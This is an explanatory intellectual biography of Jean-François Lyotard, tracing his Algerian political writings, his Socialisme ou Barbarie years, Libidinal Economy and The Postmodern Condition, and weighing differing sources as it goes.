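# Jean-François Lyotard: his career from Socialisme ou Barbarie to the philosophy of the postmodern

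## Algeria and Socialisme ou Barbarie, 1924–1966

Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998) was a French philosopher best known for *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), which made "postmodern" a term that philosophers debate. He was in his mid-fifties when it came out. Before that he had taught in schools and universities, and from 1954 to 1966 he had given most of his energy to two very small French far-left groups. His subject in those years was Algeria, where the National Liberation Front (FLN) fought from 1954 to 1962 to end French rule.

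Lyotard's early life is less well documented than one might expect. Kiff Bamford published the first full biography only in 2017, and Claire Pagès, in *La biographie sans sujet* (2019), contrasts this with the several existing biographies of Derrida, Deleuze and Foucault. McLennan (2018), another reviewer of Bamford's book, called it long overdue. Reference works still disagree on basic facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998)* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018) both give his birthplace as Vincennes, while other accounts give Versailles. His move to Algeria is dated variously to 1950, 1951 and 1952, and the Stanford entry mentions it after the events of 1954. The evidence favours 1950, since the biographical note printed above Lyotard's article *Algeria* (1963) has him teaching there from 1950 to 1952, and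 in 1989 he recalled the same dates.

### Education and first posts

As a boy, Lyotard wanted to be a Dominican monk, a painter, a novelist or a historian. He twice failed the entrance examination for the École normale supérieure, the elite college that trained many of France's best-known philosophers, and studied instead at the Sorbonne, where he became friends with Gilles Deleuze. In August 1944 he served as a volunteer first-aider during the street fighting that freed Paris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the war with turning him away from an ideal of indifference and towards social questions. The change must have been slow, because his 1947 dissertation, *Indifference as an Ethical Notion*, was a study of forms of detachment in Stoic, Epicurean, Taoist and Zen thought.

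In 1950 Lyotard passed the agrégation, the competitive examination that qualifies people to teach in upper secondary schools, and took a post at the boys' lycée in Constantine, in eastern Algeria. He was already married, with a child. According to David Macey's obituary in Radical Philosophy's *Jean-François Lyotard, 1924–1998*, he apparently thought of Algeria as the end of the world and hoped to bury himself there in peace. But at a union meeting late in 1950 he met Pierre Souyri, a history teacher a year younger who was already an experienced militant and a practised Marxist analyst. Lyotard began to read Marx and became active in a trade union to which both communists and Algerian nationalists belonged.

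What Lyotard saw in Algeria mattered as much as what he read. He recalled a whole people "wronged, humiliated, denied their identity", and concluded, "I owed and I owe my awakening, tout court, to Constantine" (quoted in Cedric Cohen-Skalli's study of the Algerian writings, in Cohen and Zagury-Orly's *On History*, 2022).

In 1952 he moved to La Flèche, in western France, to teach at a school for the sons of military personnel. Pagès dates his time there to 1952–56, but most accounts place him there until 1959, when he became a junior lecturer at the Sorbonne. If he stayed until 1959, he spent the first five years of the Algerian war teaching soldiers' children while writing against the army's actions in Algeria under a pseudonym.

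His first book, *Phenomenology* (1954), dates from his time at La Flèche. Phenomenology is the method that Edmund Husserl founded at the start of the twentieth century. A phenomenologist suspends the everyday belief that the world is simply there (Husserl called this "bracketing") and describes how things appear to consciousness, in order to find what is essential to them. Lyotard saw two uses for the method in the human sciences. Researchers could use it to define what they study before they begin, since a sociologist who measures "the social" needs some idea of what the social is. They could also use it afterwards to reconsider what their results mean.

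Lyotard found phenomenology inadequate for explaining history and politics. Marxists hold that people's thinking depends on the relations of production, meaning who owns the land and the factories and who works for whom. A method that starts from consciousness has to treat class struggle as something that happens in consciousness, and Lyotard thought this was a step back from Marx. The two encyclopedias differ over whether he was himself looking for a "third way" between the subjective and the objective or rejecting the search, but both report that he judged phenomenology unable to explain how economic relations produce states of mind.

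### The group and its doctrine

Souyri and Lyotard both joined Socialisme ou Barbarie ("Socialism or Barbarism") in about 1954. Its founders, Cornelius Castoriadis and Claude Lefort, had worked together since 1946 within the Trotskyist movement, where militants used cover names. Castoriadis was Pierre Chaulieu and Lefort was Claude Montal, so their faction was known as the Chaulieu-Montal Tendency. Van der Linden (1997), in *Socialisme ou Barbarie*, notes a difference of temperament that had some bearing on later quarrels. Castoriadis had been through a Communist party and knew party discipline, while Lefort had opposed the Trotskyist leadership almost from the day he arrived.

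Castoriadis and Lefort left Trotskyism over the Soviet Union. Trotsky had called it a degenerated workers' state. He thought a bureaucracy had usurped political power, but that the system was still worth defending because it had abolished private property. Castoriadis and Lefort argued that it was not a workers' state at all. A class of officials directed production and lived off it while the workers carried out orders, so officials had replaced private owners as the exploiters. They saw the same division between those who gave orders and those who carried them out in Western factories, and in the unions and the Communist Party that claimed to speak for workers. For them, socialism meant that workers managed production themselves, and their best example was the workers' councils of the Hungarian rising of 1956.

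Castoriadis also argued that such a system is unstable because managers have to exclude workers from decisions while relying on their initiative, since production would stop if workers did only what the rules prescribe. Lyotard applied this contradiction to Algeria, along with the lesson of Russia that a revolution can remove one ruling class and produce another from its own party.

### The Algeria articles

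The group gave Lyotard responsibility for Algeria in 1955. The contents lists that accompany Amair, Bell and colleagues' *A Socialisme ou Barbarie Anthology* (2018) show his contributions issue by issue. He first appears in mid-1955 as "F. Laborde", reviewing a book on the Latin American labour movement. "The Situation in North Africa" followed in early 1956. The UC Irvine Libraries' bibliography of his work traces that article and its successors to the 1989 collection *La guerre des Algériens*, which reprints twelve in all. He signed as François Laborde until 1958 and used his own name from the winter of 1959–60, within months of leaving the military school, which may well explain the change.

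Lyotard began with the land. By his figures, colonisation had taken nearly seven and a half million acres of fields and forest from the peasants in a hundred years. The large mechanised farms that took over the land needed few workers. In Western Europe, peasants driven off the land had eventually found factory work, under miserable conditions, and a capitalist society formed around them. In Algeria, peasants lost their land, but neither the factory work nor the capitalist society followed. An estimated 40 per cent of private savings left the country each year, and French firms opposed attempts to build processing industries that would compete with them. The French state supplied 60 per cent of the investment made in 1953, much of it for dams, railways and power, which created few lasting jobs.

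Algeria had more than a million people who had lost or nearly lost their livelihoods, but hardly a working class in the Marxist sense. About 500,000 of them were farm labourers, 400,000 had emigrated to France, and only 200,000 to 250,000 worked in Algerian industry, commerce and public services.

In "Algerian Contradictions Exposed" (1958), Lyotard explained why European and Algerian wage-earners did not recognise the common interest that a Marxist would expect them to see. Even when they held the same sort of job, each sided with his own nation, because colonial rule sorted people by nationality before anything else. In the translation that Cohen-Skalli quotes, Lyotard wrote that "class borders are deeply buried under national borders". The peasantry was the exception. No European lived as an Algerian peasant did, so in the countryside being exploited and being Algerian were the same experience.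 Lyotard concluded that the revolt could only take a national form, and he deliberately called those who made it a "people", a word he knew to be un-Marxist.

Lyotard also criticised the French left in the same article. He wrote that the Communist Party opposed the war only weakly, and that the wider left kept urging negotiations on the ground that the fighting damaged France's prestige, an argument he considered chauvinist. He answered the Trotskyists in more detail. Their theory of permanent revolution held that a colonial middle class is too weak to win independence, and that the workers must therefore win it and carry on to socialism. They needed a workers' party to support, so they chose the Algerian National Movement of Messali Hadj, the FLN's rival. Lyotard objected that the theory generalised from Russia, where foreign capital had concentrated a large industrial proletariat in the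 cities before 1917. Algeria had no comparable proletariat, and most of its industrial workers were in France, 850 miles from the middle class they were supposed to overthrow.

His writing on the general strike of January 1957 in Algiers best shows his own method. Shopkeepers, dockers and clerks stayed at home, leaving the colonial administration with nobody to administer. Soldiers then drove people out of their houses and back to their places, while trucks mounted with machine guns played Arab music. The strike achieved little militarily, but for Lyotard it had exposed the colonial state as an outside force that could not function without the people it excluded. He later wrote that the army wanted to manage Algeria both with the Algerians and without them, and compared it to an employer who asks for workers' participation but never lets them decide. This analysis applies to the colony the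 contradiction that Castoriadis saw in the factory. Cohen-Skalli also hears an echo of *Phenomenology* in it, because the strikers, by suspending their ordinary activity, let everyone see what had sustained it.

In "The Social Content of the Algerian Struggle" (1959–60), Lyotard asked what five years of war had done to Algerian society. He defined a revolutionary situation as one in which people no longer live by the official institutions, and argued that Algeria fit this definition. Sons joined the guerrillas without their fathers' consent, and women took part in political and military work. Around 1950, schools reached barely 7 per cent of rural Muslim children, but by the time he wrote, peasants in the guerrilla units were learning to read because their tasks required it.

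The war also produced a group Lyotard liked much less, the FLN's permanent officials, who came from no single class and represented none. Young peasants left their villages and became paid soldiers, while lawyers and students became political commissars or delegates abroad. The longer the fighting lasted, the more they depended on their positions in the organisation for a living, and the closer they came to being a class of their own. Lyotard thought they were already a hierarchy of salaried managers, even though they organised destruction instead of production, and that they might manage the new republic in the same way after the war.

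He attached conditions to this forecast that summaries tend to omit. The officials could consolidate into a ruling class only if the war lasted long enough for them to bind large parts of the peasantry and middle classes to themselves, and if they then won a decisive victory like Dien Bien Phu, the battle that ended French rule in Indochina in 1954. Lyotard expected neither condition to be met. He thought France had too large a presence in Algeria to be driven out but no means of winning, so the two sides would negotiate a settlement that left the new bureaucracy only partly formed.

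Lyotard supported the movement because peasants and workers had intervened directly in their own society, without asking permission, and would remember that they could. He said openly that he did not think it would lead to socialism, and he thought an intelligent imperialism could provide modernisation. The demonstrations of December 1960, when unarmed Algerians filled the streets of the cities, seemed to him to confirm the importance of this direct intervention. He wrote that everybody who had been speaking for the Algerians fell silent because the Algerians were now present themselves.

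### "Algeria Evacuated" and what came after

Algeria became independent in July 1962, after the Evian agreements with France. Lyotard wrote "Algeria Evacuated" that autumn and published it in the spring of 1963. The British journal *International Socialism* printed a shortened translation that summer. "No revolution took place", he declared in the first paragraph of this disappointed article. The French administration had gone, the FLN's leaders were fighting one another, and a population with two million unemployed was mainly trying to find enough to eat. Ahmed Ben Bella, who won the power struggle, was building a state from the top down and then looking for a class to support it.

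Lyotard considered which class could lead Algeria. The Europeans who had owned most of the capital were leaving. Algerian businessmen and officials were taking over the abandoned property, but he saw them only as an association for plunder, with no programme. The workers had not distinguished their aims from those of other classes. The peasants, whom Ben Bella hailed as the force of the revolution, had rebelled because they would otherwise have been destroyed, but they had never raised the question of who should own the land or how the state should be organised.

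A partial exception came in the autumn of 1962, when peasants around Constantine and Oran occupied farms, elected management committees and shared out work and produce. The government responded by freezing sales of abandoned land and extending the committees to all abandoned firms. Lyotard noted that the state was so weak that little pressure had been needed to move it. He also noted that prefects had to approve the committees, and that an owner who came back would share management and profits with the workers.

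Algeria's economy left little room for anything bolder. The Evian accords bound the country to respect existing French interests, and under the French development plans it inherited, there would be 177 million days of farm work a year by 1968. At 265 days a year for a full-time job, that would employ 668,000 people out of a rural workforce of almost 2.7 million, and more than two million would still lack work. Lyotard concluded that socialism was not the question facing the country, because capitalism had not developed enough there to reach the point of failure. He thought no class was sufficiently formed to rule. Even the "germ of bureaucracy" in the FLN had failed to develop, since no group was strong enough to use the apparatus for its own ends and no conflict was sharp enough to require a dictatorship over all of them.

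Lyotard was right, and earlier than most of the French left, on the main point that independence would bring neither socialism nor workers' power. The FLN governed as the only legal party until a new constitution admitted others in February 1989. That reform followed the riots of October 1988, when young people in Algiers attacked party premises and fashionable shops and the army, by most accounts, killed hundreds. Mohammed Ramdani, who introduced the 1989 collection of Lyotard's articles on Algeria, took the riots as proof that Lyotard had recognised the party's degeneration during the war.

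Lyotard's description of the bureaucracy as "stillborn" has held up less well. He thought it needed a military victory to succeed, but even without one the party, army and administration formed a ruling apparatus that lasted for decades. His 1959–60 article on how a long war turns officials into a class describes that regime better than his 1963 retrospective does.

Cohen-Skalli finds a different gap, in that Lyotard hardly examined how Islam and nationalism combined in Algeria. He was also far less suspicious of nationalism, which he accepted as a lived reality, than of the Marxist idea of class. Neglecting the role of Islam proved a serious omission, because after the riots an Islamist party, the Islamic Salvation Front, won at the polls in 1991. The authorities suspended the elections early in 1992, and a decade of civil war followed.

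### Carrying money for the FLN

The analysis divided Socialisme ou Barbarie over whether revolutionaries should help the FLN if it was going to set up a new exploiting state. Some members opposed helping because they thought the outcome was already settled. Others replied that revolutionaries could not influence the most radical Algerian fighters while refusing them practical solidarity. The group eventually let each member decide, provided that nobody endangered the organisation.

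Lyotard argued strongly for helping and became a *porteur de valises*, or "suitcase carrier", one of the French people who secretly moved funds for the FLN. Pagès, drawing on Bamford's research, adds that he hid Algerians in his home. Jacobin's *Jean-François Lyotard and the Algerian Revolution* (2024) rightly calls the work dangerous, because he was a state employee aiding an organisation with which his country was at war.

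Lyotard explained his position in "The Name of Algeria", the short preface he wrote for the 1989 collection. Viewpoint Magazine's *The Name of Algeria* (2018) quotes him as saying that he felt no need "to adjust my diagnostic to my practice", or to give up the practice because of the diagnosis. He thought the Algerians were right to force the world to acknowledge their name, and that it was also essential to criticise the class society their fight was preparing. By 1989 he used the term "differend" for a conflict that no common rule can settle fairly, and he said that he had carried this one within himself.

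One can object that this treats inconsistency as a virtue, since the money he carried went to the apparatus he expected to oppress Algerian workers. But his support had never rested on the FLN's programme, and waiting for a movement with a better one would in practice have meant leaving the colonial order alone. Viewpoint Magazine adds that this kind of solidarity did not require him to identify with the people he helped. Cohen-Skalli is more critical of the preface than of the conduct. He argues that in 1989 Lyotard drew a general lesson from the articles, that every system contains something "intractable" which it cannot deal with, but passed over their more particular insight into France, which by then had a large population of Algerian descent and a far-right party campaigning against it.

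### The split and the resignation

The French working class had not fought against the Algerian War, and Lyotard came to see its passivity as part of a general withdrawal from political activity. Writing about France in 1960, he observed that "a certain idea of politics dies in this society". Castoriadis was reaching similar conclusions and took them much further. In "Modern Capitalism and Revolution", which the journal serialised from the end of 1960 under his newer pseudonym Paul Cardan, and then in "Recommencing the Revolution", he argued that the traditional workers' movement was finished. He held that capitalism could keep raising living standards and that no law of history guaranteed a crisis. Revolutionaries, he argued, should turn to the emptiness of work, to hierarchy, and to relations between men and women and between adults and the young.

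Lyotard, Souyri and several others resisted. They thought Castoriadis had declared the problem of workers' material conditions solved, and had missed that a wage demand can be a claim to dignity. They also objected that he was replacing the division of society into classes with a continuous hierarchy, which would make revolution depend on the will of enlightened individuals instead of class struggle. This was an odd position for Lyotard, who had spent seven years showing that the standard class categories did not fit Algeria, and had written that revolutionaries should discard "without remorse" any concept that forty years of history had refuted.

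"Recommencing the Revolution" circulated inside the group in March 1963 and opened the journal's first issue of 1964. This is probably why Macey, in Radical Philosophy, dates Lyotard's break to 1963, while the encyclopedias date it to 1964. Lyotard and Souyri joined the minority that became Pouvoir Ouvrier ("Workers' Power"), a group meant to preserve the Marxism that Castoriadis was abandoning. Lyotard resigned from it in 1966, after two years.

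According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lyotard resigned because he no longer believed that Marxism could account for everything. It connects this loss of belief with Algeria, where the expected revolution had failed to appear. The connection is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, because he published "Algeria Evacuated" in 1963 and then joined the more orthodox side. In "A Memorial for Marxism", the essay he later wrote about Souyri, he objected to Marxism's claim to express every opposing position in its own terms, with nothing left over. In his view, some conflicts have no common terms, and any account in a language that cannot admit this misrepresents one of the parties. Correcting the doctrine from within would therefore not have helped him, and "it became necessary to stop speaking this idiom at all". He and Souyri had talked in that idiom since Constantine,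 and their friendship did not survive the resignation.

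## Nanterre, Vincennes and the break with Marxism, 1966–1978

Lyotard was in his early forties when he resigned from Pouvoir Ouvrier in 1966, and he had published only one book, his short introduction to phenomenology. That year he left the Sorbonne for Nanterre, a new campus on the western edge of Paris. Over the next eight years he wrote two long, difficult books. In the first he criticized structuralism, the theory that systems of differences like those of a language produce meaning and much of human life. In the second he attacked Marx, which lost him many of his friends on the left.

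### Nanterre and May 1968

On 22 March 1968, students at Nanterre occupied the administration building after police had arrested opponents of the Vietnam War. The occupation gave rise to the 22 March Movement, which Lyotard joined. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he organised its demonstrations; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he helped organise the movement itself. In May the protests spread across Paris and then to the factories, where workers began one of the largest strikes in French history.

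The Communist Party helped de Gaulle's government end the events of May 1968, which scandalised much of the left. Lyotard also thought Marxists could not explain the desire that had sent middle-class students into the streets, or their alliance with workers. Structuralists could not explain these either, and according to the Stanford entry, marchers told their structuralist professors that structures don't take to the streets. Lyotard concluded that both theories left out desire and the senses.

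He gave up Marx gradually. In 1969 he published an essay on the place of alienation in Marx's thought, directed against Louis Althusser's structuralist Marxism. A year later he told Brigitte Devismes, his former student at Nanterre, that theory had to criticise intolerable social relations and overturn them. Lyotard and Bamford's *Jean-Francois Lyotard* (2020), a collection of his interviews and debates, reprints the conversation. From 1968 to 1970 he held a research post at the CNRS, the national research body, then moved to Vincennes.

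### The philosophy department at Vincennes

The government set up an experimental university at Vincennes, on the eastern side of Paris, in response to the revolt. It opened in December 1968 and admitted people with jobs and people who had never finished school. Michel Foucault was the first head of philosophy. *La pédagogie charismatique de Gilles Deleuze à Vincennes* (Soulié, 2017) describes how quickly he lost control of the department. Foucault had been in Tunis during May 1968 and hardly knew the young militant philosophers, so he took advice on hiring from Alain Badiou, who was thirty-one, and ended up with a large Maoist majority. At the first planning meeting, in Foucault's home, Étienne Balibar proposed that students should acquire by rational steps what their teachers had taken so long to learn. Jacques Rancière replied that knowledge was a political reality, not a technique.

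Rancière's side won, and courses in logic and the philosophy of science soon disappeared. Squads of Maoists visited classes to check them for ideological conformity, and some lecturers passed everyone who enrolled. In January 1970 the department lost its national accreditation, so its graduates could no longer teach in secondary schools.

Lyotard arrived later that year, as Foucault was leaving for the Collège de France. He joined Gilles Deleuze, a friend from his student days, and François Châtelet, who held the department together until his death. Fewer students now enrolled for philosophy degrees, but artists, employees, foreigners and students from other departments filled the classrooms. Beginners sat beside doctoral candidates, and lecturers taught whatever they liked. Soulié points out the irony that these revolutionaries had created a free market, in which teachers competed for students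 through their charisma and political networks.

According to Pagès, Lyotard's seminars were as full as Deleuze's by the mid-1970s, and he kept them tightly organised and did not let them turn into informal discussion. This was typical of the department. Soulié found that formal lectures, which the students of 1968 had wanted to abolish, remained common there, especially among its older and better-known members.

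Lyotard's academic rank never matched the size of his audience. He became *maître de conférences*, a middle grade, in 1972, held no chair between 1975 and his retirement in 1987, and finished on the second step of the professorial scale. American universities were more welcoming and invited him regularly after a first visit to San Diego in 1974. In 1980 the university, by then called Paris VIII, had to move to Saint-Denis, north of Paris, and many who had worked at Vincennes saw this as the end of the experiment.

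### Discourse, Figure

Lyotard developed *Discourse, Figure* (1971) at Nanterre between 1967 and 1969 and submitted it for the *doctorat d'État*, the higher French doctorate. Deleuze and the experimental novelist Michel Butor sat on the jury. Lyotard had attended the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's seminars in the mid-1960s, and much of the book responds to them.

For a structuralist, a sign has meaning because it differs from the other signs in its system. A red traffic light means "stop" only because there is a green one that means "go". Likewise, a reader has to tell an "a" from an "o", but beyond that the thickness and colour of the letters don't matter. Lyotard called this kind of meaning discourse. He used the word figure for what people see, where thickness and colour do matter. He thought philosophers since Plato had trusted discourse and looked down on the senses.

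Lyotard then argued that each side of this opposition is present in the other. Poets use rhythm and image to do what no dictionary definition can, and medieval scribes turned capital letters into pictures, so there is figure within discourse. The visible world also contains discourse, because people can find their way across a room only by sorting what they see into separate, recognisable things. He therefore used a further term, the figural, for whatever disrupts the established order in either domain. He objected to structuralists explaining everything visible and felt as if it were text, but he did not want figure to replace discourse.

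One of the book's plates reproduces Paul Klee's *Fragmenta Veneris*, which shows the abstracted limbs of a broken-up body. A viewer who picks out a limb, or connects the limbs with the Venus of the title, is more or less reading. But the parts do not make up a whole woman, and the viewer is left looking at lines. In May 1972 the review *La Quinzaine littéraire* printed the same picture, turned the wrong way, with an interview with Lyotard. Bamford calls this a hackneyed mistake, but it happens to illustrate the argument, because turning a drawing on its side makes it a different drawing, while a page of print remains the same text.

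Lacan held that the unconscious is structured like a language. Freud had described how dreams disguise a wish, for instance by condensing several people into one image or by displacing the emphasis onto a trivial detail. Lacan identified condensation with metaphor and displacement with metonymy, which made a dream something like a sentence in unfamiliar figures of speech. Lyotard answered him in a study called "The Dream-Work Does Not Think", a title that echoes a remark of Freud's. Concepts work by opposition, so that a thing is either this or not this. According to Freud, the unconscious has no negation, and a dreamer can meet someone who is both dead and alive. Lyotard concluded that a dream results from a force that squeezes and distorts words and images as if they were physical material, so there is no second text underneath for the analyst to read.

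A follower of Lacan could reply that Lacan never meant ordinary speech, and that metaphor also breaks the rules of literal language. The reply has some weight, since Lyotard himself found figures at work inside language. The remaining dispute is whether anything in the unconscious escapes decoding altogether. Lyotard pressed this point three years later, when he objected that Lacan splits the subject in two but has the hidden half go on talking. The halves can then still converse, and language restores the unity that the split was supposed to destroy. In 1975 Lyotard and Deleuze also protested against Lacan's influence at Vincennes in a joint letter to the journal *Les Temps modernes*.

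Deleuze reviewed *Discourse, Figure* warmly and praised Lyotard for making his argument visible instead of only stating it. Few others took notice. Lyotard later said that people ignored the book because it explicitly opposed structuralism. An English translation did not appear until 2011. The book's politics are easy to miss, and the Canadian Society for Continental Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard, Discourse, Figure* (2014), a review of the translation, recommends reading it beside *Dérive à partir de Marx et Freud* (1973), a more openly political collection of texts from before and during the Nanterre years.

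### Libidinal Economy

Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974, in English 1993) extends this account of desire from dreams and pictures to the whole of society. Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari had attempted something similar two years earlier in *Anti-Oedipus*. Freud called the energy of the drives "libido", and French translators rendered his word for attaching that energy to an object as *investissement*, which is also the ordinary French word for financial investment. Lyotard drew on both meanings. In his account, a banker, a believer and a factory worker all invest desire, and an institution lasts only as long as people keep investing desire in it.

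He explained this with an image at the start of the book, which gives instructions for cutting up a human body and spreading out all its surfaces, including the skin, intestines and nerves. The reader then adds the things that desire attaches to these organs, such as colours for the retina and favourite words for the mouth. Lyotard twists the resulting long band once and joins its ends to make a Möbius strip. A finger moving along the strip covers what look like both sides without crossing an edge, so the strip has only one side, and no inside or outside. Desire races round it at random, and the band glows with heat.

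Then the band slows and cools into a bar that separates "this" from "not this", which is how conceptual thought begins. When the bar comes to rest, it closes off a space like a theatre, where spectators inside watch a representation of the world outside. "Theory" and "theatre" come from the same Greek verb for looking, and for Lyotard a theorist is such a spectator. He called the whole story a theoretical fiction, meant to show that stable institutions are cooled desire, though they present themselves as permanent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of political institutions, which draw the wish to change society away from violent outbursts and into moderate action.

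Lyotard held that desire exists only inside a structure, and that the desire inside any structure can break it down. He therefore did not call for desire to be set free, and he thought no society was exempt from this process. His main opponent on this point was the sociologist Jean Baudrillard, who contrasted capitalism with the "symbolic exchange" of gifts in so-called primitive societies. Lyotard replied that there are no primitive societies. He argued that people who exchange gifts also keep careful accounts of the relatives, words and animals they give and receive, and that they use strong emotion to maintain their social order. He also found as much intensity in capitalist exchange as in any ritual. He concluded that a revolution could not restore a society in which desire was free of exploitation, because none had ever existed.

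### Against alienation

In Marx's early theory, workers under capitalism are alienated because their own activity and its products confront them as an alien power, and the revolution will restore what they have lost. Lyotard thought this was a religious story. He quoted Marx's 1843 statement that the proletariat is the total loss of humanity and can redeem itself only by a total redemption of humanity, and he recognised the Christian martyr in it. He also denied that human beings had ever been whole, writing that the body of a "savage" was no more whole than that of a nineteenth-century Scottish miner.

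Lyotard then made the claim for which the book is notorious, that the English poor who went into the factories enjoyed it. Marxists say they went because otherwise they would have starved. Lyotard told his readers to "hang on tight and spit on me", and asserted that the workers enjoyed "the mad destruction of their organic body", the break-up of their villages and families, and the anonymity of the suburbs and the pubs. His word was *jouissance*, which covers a pleasure so extreme that it cannot be separated from pain. He granted that capital had imposed the destruction and that workers suffered. He also held that their enjoyment was compatible with the fiercest revolts. He was angry at intellectuals who pitied the workers and offered to give them back their dignity.

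Lyotard's evidence is thin. He cites the ear specialist Alfred Tomatis, who examined a man working next to an alternator that ran at 20,000 hertz and found that the man's ear no longer responded in that range. The man's body had adapted to the machine, but it does not follow that he enjoyed it. Lyotard quotes no English worker in support. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that people become attached to hard and damaging work, and that a theory describing them only as victims misses part of their lives.

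In 1963 Lyotard had still defended wage demands as claims to dignity, but ten years later he wrote that "there is no dignity", either for the Algerians who had risen against France or for workers who broke machines. He also returned to the split in Socialisme ou Barbarie, in a passage he called a parenthesis of hatred. Castoriadis had replaced exploitation with the loss of human creativity, which Lyotard regarded as alienation under another name, with "man made god" as its new religion. Lyotard's own faction had passed for traditionalists, but he now described it as a camp for refugees who had little in common, which helps to explain why he had joined the more orthodox side. By 1974 he wanted to drop the idea of revolution, because he thought that reversing positions left the positions themselves in place.

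### The "evil book" and the question of justice

If nobody is alienated and every institution runs on desire, it is hard to see what could be wrong with any of them. Deleuze and Guattari had distinguished fascist desire from the liberating kind, but Lyotard thought nobody could draw this line. He wrote that there are "not good or bad intensities, then, but intensity or its decompression". The Stanford entry asks from what position, in that case, anyone could call one arrangement of desire worse than another. Lyotard had anticipated the difficulty. He imagined a reader objecting that investment in the capitalist system leads to domination, exploitation and even extermination, and his answer, "Quite true; but also to masochism", concedes this without giving a reason to oppose it.

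In the book, Lyotard does prefer looser structures, in which desire can take several forms, to those presented as the only correct interpretation of events. But this preference does not help anyone decide whether a particular factory or colonial war is unjust. Intensity does not help either, since a massacre may be very intense. The style made the problem worse, with sentences that run on for most of a page and mix philosophy with obscenity. Lyotard later admitted that the dominance of style in the book showed that its contents were impossible to argue about.

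Lyotard later called *Libidinal Economy* (1974) "my evil book", and in his published lectures, *Peregrinations* (1988), he thanked God that it had found so few readers. He said that those readers had taken it for a rhetorical exercise and had not noticed the upheaval it had required of him. Its translator, Iain Hamilton Grant, thinks this penance excessive. He reads the book as a serious attempt to do without critique, on the ground that critics remain tied to whatever they criticise. His reading is a fair account of Lyotard's aim, but it does not answer the objection about injustice, which Lyotard himself came to accept. In 1979 Lyotard dismissed his writings of this period as a "metaphysics of desire", and he later described *The Differend* (1983) as an attempt to say the same things without setting aside problems as important as justice.

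In *Libidinal Economy*, Lyotard had admired the late Roman religion that Augustine mocked for having a separate god for every act, even the untying of a bride's girdle. He admired it because it valued each act for itself rather than by reference to one supreme law. In the later 1970s he developed this idea into what he called paganism and brought back the need for judgement, a theme he took up in *Just Gaming* (1979). He still refused to go back to Marxism or to any other theory that claimed to cover every case, so he had to explain how people can judge between just and unjust without a common standard.

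## The Postmodern Condition and The Differend, 1979–1983

In the late 1970s the president of Quebec's Council of Universities asked Lyotard for a report on knowledge in the most developed societies. University authorities were beginning to suspect that computer networks would matter to them. Lyotard turned the report into a book, *The Postmodern Condition* (1979). In it he warned readers that he was a philosopher and not an expert, since an expert knows what he knows and what he does not. He dedicated the book to the philosophy institute at Vincennes at a time when, he wrote, the university was "nearing what may be its end". The institute moved to Saint-Denis a year later.

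The University of Minnesota Press published an English translation of *The Postmodern Condition* in 1984, in a series on literary theory. This edition added a foreword by the American Marxist critic Fredric Jameson and an essay on art that Lyotard had written in 1982. English-speaking readers therefore encountered a report on universities and computers as a contribution to debates about culture.

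American sociologists and critics used the word "postmodern" before Lyotard did, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the translation of his book did much to bring it into philosophy. Hostile critics soon applied the word to Foucault, Derrida, Deleuze and others who often disagreed with one another, and accused them all of denying that there are facts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi sided with the scientists in the "Science Wars" of the 1990s, a quarrel over whether scholars in the humanities were undermining science. Shalizi reread the book years later and concluded in *Comment dit-on "Alvin Toffler's The Third Wave (1980)" en français?* (2020) that its English-speaking readers had mostly misunderstood it, because a single sentence had come to stand for the whole.

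### Two stories about science

That sentence is "Simplifying to the extreme, I define postmodern as incredulity toward metanarratives." For Lyotard, a metanarrative (in French *grand récit*, "big story") was a story that explains why science is worth pursuing and why the institutions around it deserve support. He thought scientists needed such a story because they cannot justify their own rules by experiment.

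To explain why, Lyotard borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a kind of speech with its own rules, as chess has rules for moving each piece. Someone who says "The university is sick" claims to know something, and listeners may agree or disagree, but someone who says "Give money to the university" expects them to act. Scientists play a game of descriptions, but its rule "Accept only claims that pass these tests" is a prescription, and no description can justify it.

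Lyotard described two stories that had filled the gap. In the French one, humanity is the hero. Priests and tyrants have kept the people from knowledge, and science will help free them. Scientists tell citizens what is possible, citizens decide what is just, and a scientist may refuse to serve a government that does not represent the citizens. Politicians of the Third Republic (1870–1940) relied on this story in their policy for primary schools.

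The German story dates from the founding of the University of Berlin between 1807 and 1810. Wilhelm von Humboldt, who settled its plan, wanted scholars to pursue science for its own sake and also to train the nation's character. These aims were compatible only if all the sciences formed a whole, described by philosophers, in which the search for truth coincided with the search for justice. In his *Encyclopedia*, Hegel tried to describe this whole as the history of a single Spirit coming to know itself. Lyotard thought Marxists had wavered between the two stories. Under Stalin, Marxists treated the sciences merely as illustrations of the march to socialism, while the critical theorists of the Frankfurt School valued knowledge that would help the proletariat free itself.

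This history is narrow. Shalizi points out that Lyotard ignored Britain and never asked whether American universities copied Berlin's philosophy as well as its organisation.

### Why people stopped believing them

Lyotard mentioned some outside causes, such as the growth of technology after 1945 and the revival of liberal capitalism, but he thought both stories had been vulnerable from the start. Humboldt's successors held that a scientific statement is knowledge only if it has a place in the life of Spirit. A scientist can ask what evidence there is for Spirit, but philosophers have to assume it to tell the story. The French story fails at the step from true descriptions to just laws. "The door is closed" does not imply "Open the door", and scientists have no special competence to say whether anyone should.

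Shalizi recognises here the old distinction between "is" and "ought", which Max Weber, Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper all accepted. On his reading, Lyotard doubted myths about the value of science but did not dispute its results. This reading is mostly right, and it answers those who cited the slogan as proof that Lyotard did not believe in facts.

Critics have also objected that the end of grand narratives is itself a grand narrative. The book does tell a story, in which an age of belief is followed by a crisis in the late nineteenth century, a period of mourning in Vienna and a new age from the end of the 1950s. Lyotard does not quite contradict himself, because he defined a metanarrative by its use in justifying knowledge and institutions, and his own story does not justify any. But he had little evidence for it. He wrote that most people no longer even felt nostalgia for the lost narratives,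 but did not cite anyone who had asked them. In his foreword to the 1984 translation, Jameson suggested that people still thought and acted by these narratives without noticing.

### Knowledge for sale

Lyotard expected computers to complete the change. He predicted that scholars would abandon any learning they could not translate into quantities of information. He thought the German ideal of *Bildung*, in which acquiring knowledge forms a person's mind, was already becoming obsolete, because people would increasingly produce knowledge to sell it. He compared knowledge to money, which most people spend on daily needs and a few invest. Workers would likewise have the knowledge they needed to keep going, and decision makers the knowledge they needed to plan.

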